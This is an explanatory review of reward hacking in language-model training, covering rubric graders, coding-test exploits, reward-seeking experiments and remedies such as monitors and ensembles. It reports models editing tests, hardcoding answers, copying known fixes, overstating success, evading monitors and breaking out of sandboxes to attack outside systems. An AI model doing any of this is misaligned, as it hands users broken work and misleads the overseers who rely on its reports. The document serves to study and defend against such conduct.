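Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics ask for too many things to be present and too few to be absent. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something ("presence" criteria) carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something ("absence" criteria) carried 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for safety disclaimers alone it rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

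They then checked whether answers to the same question contained more errors at the points in training when those answers met more presence criteria. The number of false claims rose with the number of criteria met (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false did not (correlation −0.01). The model made more claims, and about the same share of them were false. The additional false claims still matter to a patient who acts on one. The judges were also instructed to count false claims, which would lower a long answer's rating even if its error rate had not changed.

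These correlations can't establish the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Answers got longer and met more presence criteria over the run, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Scores on absence criteria showed no upward trend, which may be the only reason they didn't correlate with length.

The researchers found a weaker version of the pattern on HealthBench and connect this with its better balance, since absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight there. But they had trained the model on RubricHub's rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics couldn't have affected how the model wrote its answers. That balance therefore can't explain why judges without a rubric saw overall quality decline by 0.24 instead of 1.02. A difference in the questions probably explains it.

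*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence because it tested one change at a time. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as it moved when an answer was merely rephrased. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

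They blame adding up points more than the missing criteria, because an answer can miss an emergency and make up the points by meeting easy criteria. They sorted the same criteria, without rewording them, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Having the grader read the whole list and give a single score worked about as well, at 36.7. Changing the weights did not help, and a KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

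Their complete method also rewrites each group as a single description with a *failure clause*, a sentence that voids the group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The method scored 34.5 without the clauses and 36.8 with them, a difference within the variation between runs. The clauses are the closest thing in the experiment to adding missing criteria, so the lack of a clear gain counts somewhat against Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. But more than half of the loss remained under every way of combining the criteria, and the clauses covered only the failures that a language model listed in advance. Grouping couldn't fix the ankle example either. The long answer mentions all five topics, so it scores 1.0 under any grouping, and only a criterion about truth would lower its score.

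Both explanations therefore seem partly right in medicine. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them into groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered more there. The medical data itself was not the cause. Training the same model to imitate example answers from RubricHub, without any reward, raised its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 66.3, although its score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

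## Tests as the reward: false passes and what models learn from them

Test suites can have the same trouble as rubrics because somebody has to choose what to test, even though a program either produces the expected output or doesn't. Suppose a developer tests a leap-year function on 2000, 2023 and 2024. Two wrong programs could pass all three tests and score 1, the same as a correct program. One checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, so it is wrong about 1900, 2100 and 2200. The other stores the three expected answers and returns "no" for every other year, so it misses 95 of the 97 leap years between 1801 and 2200.

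A model can pass any tests it can see by storing the expected answers, so training can turn this into a habit. Coding agents have many chances to learn such habits because they work in a folder of files and run their own commands. An agent may be able to read the tests, edit them or find a finished solution among the files.

### How often tests accept wrong code

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with tests used to judge whether a model's fix works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for wrong fixes that would pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks. With so few tasks, the share for the whole benchmark could plausibly be between 18% and 42%. For 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for training coding agents, the figure was 25% with only one attempt at each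 task.

Rajan also compared the results of 134 models and agents on the benchmark. Their pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. If weak tests caused the whole difference, they would add about 4 points to a typical overall score. The difference doesn't show that the models were cheating, because a genuine but incomplete attempt at a fix is also more likely to pass a weak test, and the difficulty ratings may have missed something that made those tasks easier.

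Tests can miss more in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

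The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The gap averaged 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most striking failure was a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it selected the fake over the real one. No weights changed during this run, so selection by a flawed score was enough to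 cause the failure.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked alone but failed together, and adding visible tests of combined features helped with only some programs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking because the specification required the features to work together. This stretches the term, since a programmer who tried hard but wasn't quite good enough would leave the same sort of gap. The measure therefore mixes cheating with lack of skill.

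### When no honest answer can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated cheating from honest success by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. One version changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model could then pass only by violating the description, so the researchers treated every pass as cheating.

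The study used altered versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs.

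Some cheating was hard to recognise. One model described a wrong change to a database program as "backward compatibility", and the language model monitoring it accepted that explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

In *ImpossibleBench*, the models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require some understanding of the code. This is consistent with the finding that hard questions encourage exploits during training, where exploits help most when few honest answers pass. No honest answer passes in *ImpossibleBench* at any difficulty, so harder tasks don't give exploits that added advantage.

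These rates apply when a model's tests conflict with its instructions, which is uncommon in ordinary work. The same model would cheat far less often on tasks with sound tests.

### Telling a model not to cheat

Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it from cheating. Rogero reproduces an early test of this from June 2025 by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. With the original instructions, the rate of reward hacking was 80%. Adding "Please do not cheat" left it at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When the instructions asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%.

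Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests that each comes from only about 20 runs. The rise to 95% may well be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to solving the problem. The high rates also depend on the choice of task. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reported in April 2025 that METR had found reward hacking in only 1% to 2% of test cases with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

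Zhong and colleagues had more success with instructions. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose → strict instructions, LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | not reported here |
| Loose → strict instructions, SWE-bench | 66% → 54% | not reported here | 55% → 50% |
| Adding an option to hand the task to a person, SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

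One of the loose prompts also told the model to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating it produced was arguably obedience. The strict prompt forbade cheating, described the situation the model would meet, and told it to stop and explain instead. METR's requests gave the model no other way to finish, which may be why they had so little effect. The drop in cheating when GPT-5 could hand the task to a person supports that explanation. But the tasks also differed, and even the strict prompt did little on SWE-bench by itself.

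### When the answer is within reach

A model can also pass sound tests by finding somebody else's solution instead of solving the problem. Benchmarks built from old bugs are vulnerable to this because the projects have already published the fixes. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool and trains its own coding model, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of this kind. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit. A language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own history.

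The company then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by less than a point.

Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it copied a fix. If it passed 87.1% of the audited tasks, the 63% of passes that used a copied fix amount to about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points when copying became difficult. Some of that fall may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

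Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with other sellers of coding agents, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But he also reports that Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, which reflects badly on the company. The amount of cheating also depends on the set-up, and attempts increased when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

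An engineer who found an existing fix would sensibly use it, so whether this is cheating depends on what the developer wants to measure. But rewarding it in training would teach a model to search for old answers instead of repairing code. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a similar case, in which a reinforcement-learning run's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, above much larger ones. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so Poolside's staff suspected reward hacking and easily found the exploit, which nobody had planted as an experiment.

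### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop using the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage is much higher than for the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed, but the faulty problems it found still make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

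OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to a software vendor's summary (Hyrax, 2026), the faults include tests that are too strict or too lenient and instructions that omit something the tests require. In one task, the instructions showed one space before a character, but the hidden tests required two.

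A model trained on such a task could pass reliably only by guessing or discovering what the tests required. Some of these tasks are in effect unintended *ImpossibleBench* tasks. Rewarding success on them teaches a model to pay attention to the grader when it conflicts with the instructions.

### Do abler models cheat more?

The newest published rates at which models bypass evaluations vary widely. Gray Swan, an AI security company, released results for 25 test scenarios in December 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

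iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 other tests with Nvidia. Twenty-five scenarios can't represent all the work that people give to agents. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

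If ability alone determined cheating, such large differences between leading companies would be surprising. Earlier studies disagree even about the direction of the effect.

| Study | What it measured | Did abler models do it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the task | Generally yes, but newer Claude models did it less |
| Jain | Score lost when known fixes are out of reach | Yes for Claude models, with smaller gaps for GPT models |
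| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | No, less |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The gap in *SpecBench* shrinks as a model gets better at programming, since most of the gap comes from programs that don't quite work. A more capable model can also do more of the tasks, so it has less need to cheat. But finding a published fix or working around contradictory tests takes skill, so a weak model in the other studies may look honest because it can't cheat successfully. EleutherAI found that Meta's Llama models were much worse at finding exploits, even when prompted to.

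Training affects whether a model takes shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rate of shortcut-taking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was far from the most capable of the 13. The related model DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. Thaman attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but V3 had also been trained to be a good assistant, while R1-Zero had not. R1-Zero therefore shows what reinforcement learning on rule-checked answers can do without much other training to restrain it.

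Rogero concludes that the evidence on how often models cheat is mixed, but that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. He reports that in June 2026 METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. A later OpenAI model now has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's evaluation. OpenAI may have improved its training, but we can't conclude that from these results because the two evaluations used different tasks.

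The behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which Transluce, a research organisation, often found models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

### When the grader becomes the goal

These measurements record what a model does but give little evidence of why. A model may keep a promise because its developers want honesty, or because it expects the grader to check for honesty. The two motives look the same as long as the grader rewards honesty.

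*Reward seeking* is a model's tendency to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards, even against the designers' wishes. The summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can learn a reward hack, such as skipping difficult tests, without any concept of a grader. A reward seeker can also behave well if it believes good behaviour scores best.

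In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to tell the two motives apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. They chose this over stating the preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

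They made two copies of each model. One copy learned from the documents that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents had to describe both parties, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it. The measure is

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when the grader prefers single ones.

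If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be +40 points, and the model would be following the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean it was following the leadership's. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs, so neither preference is better on its merits.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please in nearly every comparison. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

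They then applied it to four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run for capability that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to any preference in the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

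A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In the documents, the grader and the leadership held opposite views on whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
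|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behaviour little. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though the same documents said that its developers' leaders wanted the task finished. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports.

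The documents planted beliefs about the grader, but nobody had deliberately trained these checkpoints to prefer the grader. This makes the experiment better evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning than one that teaches a model to cheat. It still covers only one training run, and the checkpoints had none of the safety training developers normally add before release. The documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to revise them extensively to get reliable results, so if the method found no reward seeking in a new model, the reason might be that the documents failed.

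They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack programming tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so learning to hack tests seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

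### Letting models cheat to see what else they learn

To find out whether the effects of cheating spread, researchers have also deliberately trained models to cheat. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of fairly harmless cheating. The models then cheated more on tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. This shows that the habit can spread, but not how a model would acquire it, because imitating examples differs from discovering an exploit through reward.

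Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning itself in November 2025. Rogero reports that learning to reward hack greatly increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked the model only by chatting with it could have thought the problem was solved.

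In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment, in which it trained an Opus-sized model in 80 of its own production environments that the company knew were exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

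The model appeared to behave well where there was no clear grader, or where misconduct would not have earned a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage, or seeking reward beyond the task at hand. These findings are somewhat reassuring, though the absence of sabotage is hard to reconcile with the 2025 experiment. They also make such a model hard to assess, because ordinary tests of behaviour would reveal little about it.

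Anthropic chose the exploitable environments deliberately, but it did not directly train the model to attack anyone. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack in these exercises, so something in the further training caused the change. Reward hacking is a plausible cause, but long training on difficult tasks might also make a model more persistent. A comparison with a model trained for equally long in environments it could not exploit would therefore be more convincing.

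The experiment shows that rewarding a great deal of cheating can lead to serious misconduct. How often ordinary training leads to such misconduct depends on how many exploitable environments a developer misses and whether the model finds the exploits. Anthropic considers its experiment a plausible picture of a training run without its usual efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking. Rajan's results suggest that exploitable environments are easy to miss. EleutherAI's smaller models learned to exploit such environments slowly, if at all.

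Evidence also comes from training that nobody designed as an experiment. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026 before the company noticed. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and the models found another way in. In July they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Anthropic tentatively suggests that reward hacking in training may have contributed to such incidents. Its simulations make that more plausible but can't establish why another company's models behaved as they did.

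### Inoculation prompting

If the instructions forbid an exploit but the grader rewards it, the model can earn reward by disobeying. Training may then teach it to disregard its instructions as well as to use the exploit. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer leaves the reward unchanged but tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so exploiting the tests is no longer disobedient.

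MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented the wider misconduct more effectively than human feedback, according to Rogero. It also gives the model no incentive to hide its exploits, so developers can still see where their tests are weak.

Researchers don't fully understand why inoculation prompting works, and the Anthropic team recommended it only alongside other safeguards. Højmark and colleagues explain it as narrowing the difference between what the developer asks for and what the grader rewards. They also cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that it can still lead to unwanted behaviour in other situations. According to that paper's title, common remedies can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers", so a model may behave well in most tests but badly when something resembles its training. Inoculation prompting also leaves the faulty tests in place, so the model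 still earns rewards for code that doesn't work.

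## Choosing, checking and revising a grader

Remedies for a convenient evaluation change different parts of training, such as the question experts answer or the evidence a grader can inspect. Most have worked in at least one experiment, but each leaves some kind of error for the policy to exploit. An organisation that uses them still has to check the outputs in a way that doesn't feed into the reward.

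### Asking experts which piece of work is better

Experts who can't write down their standard can often choose the better of two pieces of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to test models for OpenAI. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. For each task, other experts in the same occupation received the request, its source files and two or more unlabelled results. They ranked the results and gave their reasons without anyone having to write a rubric first.

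A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. Agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts, and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two graders choosing between the two pieces of work by coin toss would score 50%. The chance level was probably higher than that, because even the best model matched or beat the human in only 47.6% of comparisons. Two graders who each chose at random, but favoured the human's work 65% of the time, would score about 55%.

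A benchmark can still be useful when individual verdicts are unreliable, because it averages nine of them for each task and model. Systematic errors are more worrying if the verdicts become a reward. The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. Training an OpenAI model on that grader could reinforce whichever features of its own style the grader favours.

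Comparisons also don't record how bad a losing answer is, so a win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one as the same loss. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". *GDPval* also excludes tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, so it doesn't test comparisons where they would be most useful.

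*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) tried cheaper judges on the same tasks. Its three small models agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts, and one of them matched human experts in 23 of 32 cases. With so few cases, that model's true match rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

An organisation that already has a rubric can use an expert's comparisons of answers to set the weights. If the expert prefers a short, accurate answer to a complete one with a mistake, any weights that rank the complete answer higher are wrong for that expert. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this with 80 evaluators, using up to eight early comparisons from each. Sometimes no set of weights can fit a person's choices, which means that the person isn't simply adding up points. The paper concludes that even weights that do fit need a separate audit.

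### Adding criteria as new faults appear

Comparing answers can also show what a rubric lacks. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for missing criteria during training. For each question, the current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers. o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns any important difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a new criterion with a weight. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and the grader scores the answers against these and the human-written ones.

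One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer still gets all 9 points if it adds an irrelevant fact about acids, and it gets no extra points for adding the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric's author might not notice either problem until the policy wrote such answers.

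The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions and, separately, on science and mathematics questions. The table gives results for the version that took its comparison answers from the previous training step.

| Test | Human-written rubrics only | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general questions | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
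| Rubric score, expert questions | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 36.2% | 38.1% |

AlpacaEval has a language model compare a model's answers with reference answers. Correcting for length shrinks the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers may explain much of it. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and the gain is about four of them. The rubric scores are better evidence because people wrote the test rubrics and those rubrics contained none of the new criteria. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that such scores can rise while the answers get worse, and Rezaei and colleagues didn't check for this with independent experts.

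The choice of method mattered. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric lowered the score on general questions to 59.4. When o3-mini looked at single answers instead of pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a number that depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers that limit. They assume that the new criterion is right and that the grader applies it correctly, so the limit doesn't account for the harm from a bad suggested criterion.

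The method can miss faults that both sets of answers share. The instructions forbid o3-mini from adding criteria from its own knowledge, so if every answer omits the same safety warning, no criterion will cover it. A habit that grows slowly will also look almost the same in two neighbouring versions of the policy. Comparing with the original model should make it easier to see, though both versions of the method got similar results.

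A developer who wants to replace the whole reward must also decide when to compare the candidates. *RHyVE* (2026) compared candidate rewards for simulated robots by training copies of the same checkpoint, one with each reward. The best reward depended on how competent the policy already was, and comparisons at the earliest checkpoint were unreliable. The developer may therefore need to retest later a grader that did best on the starting model.

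### Limiting how far the policy moves

An organisation with a flawed grader can limit the damage by optimising less, either by stopping early or by penalising change from the starting model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes an alternative to the usual KL penalty, derived from a definition of a reasonable proxy.

A traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that a *base policy* produces. For a chatbot, the base policy could be the model before reinforcement learning. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

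This definition is far less strict than Skalse and colleagues' test, because it allows the proxy to be badly wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. It also excludes rewards that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. But it ignores some declines that a developer would care about. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the panel's score fell late in training but stayed above its starting point, so the fall isn't reward hacking by this definition.

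The definition leads to a guarantee. If we measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

gain in quality ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] / *r*.

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is computed by dividing each behaviour's new frequency by its old one, subtracting 1, squaring the result and averaging over the base policy's behaviour. If *r* is 0.8 and a policy gains 1 on the proxy at a divergence of 1, quality has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy instead gains 1.2 at a divergence of 4, the guaranteed gain in quality is zero.

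KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between new and old frequencies, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so chi-squared rises much faster when a rare behaviour becomes common. Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart shows the difference. A policy that raises the chance of an enormous score from one in a billion to one in a hundred has a KL divergence of only about 0.15, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

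Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual penalty, which compares policies' action probabilities, with one that compares how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. This matters most for agents that act over many steps, since one different turn can take a car to streets it would never otherwise have reached.

They tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a chatbot trained on human preferences. Their approach gave a higher true reward than the usual penalty in all four. In some settings, they struggled to find a strength for the usual penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement. Chi-squared also often gave better results than KL, and tended to be less sensitive to the chosen strength.

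These experiments needed a true reward that the researchers could compute. An organisation that can't state its standard doesn't have one, but it could still estimate *r* by asking experts to rate a few hundred of the starting model's outputs. The penalty's main weakness is that it discourages all rare behaviour alike. If the starting model writes a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, learning to write one every time incurs the same penalty as learning to use an equally rare cheat every time.

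### Combining reward models

If five reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit all of them than to exploit one. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

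The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On a summarising task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about outputs that optimisation had selected. When two models with different original seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several graders, for example by subtracting their standard deviation from their average. If one of five graders gives a bad answer a score of 5 and the others give it 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the answer scores −1. But if all five wrongly give it 1, the standard deviation is 0 and the answer still scores 1.

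Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models were harder to exploit than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained with different random seeds. However, ensembles didn't remove errors that all their members shared. Models trained to summarise accurately wrote summaries that were too short, those trained on general preferences about summaries wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused the same formulaic layout. Within each task, the reward models had learned from the same data, so they could all pick up the same accidental pattern.

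Suppose five graders each accept a certain kind of bad answer 20% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority accepts such an answer about 6% of the time if the graders' errors are independent, but still 20% of the time if all five make the same errors. An ensemble therefore reduces only the errors that its members don't share, and the policy can still exploit the shared ones.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had language models judge whether an article supported its summary. The models matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time. Two judges that were each right 72% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree about 60% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time,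 and some of the labels are probably wrong, which would make the two models' errors look more alike than they are. Even so, the two do seem to rely on similar features of the text.

Ensembles also cost more to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that save money by having the members share most of one network. These cheaper ensembles may protect less well against shared errors, since members with the same original training had too much in common.

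### Giving the grader more to inspect

A grader that reads only the final output can't detect a fault in how the model produced it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, addresses this problem for coding agents. It compares graders by three properties and argues that each common kind has only two.

| Grader | Cheap enough for training | Captures what the user wants | Withstands optimisation |
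|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a small part | Fairly well |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The table's last two entries are too favourable. GPT-4o-mini often misapplied explicit criteria, and the human judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Experts with enough time would probably do better than people with a three-minute limit, but nobody has trained a policy against expert review for long enough to find out.

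The Qwen team's clearest results come from monitoring how an agent reached its answer. In one analysis, the agent retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery were more common but passed only 41% of the time. The team then built a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network use and edits, and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

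| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points, so a developer looking only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. However, "suspicious" here means flagged by the monitor, and training penalised whatever the monitor could detect. The policy may have stopped cheating, or it may partly have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A different monitor, or people reading a sample of the passing attempts, could help distinguish these possibilities.

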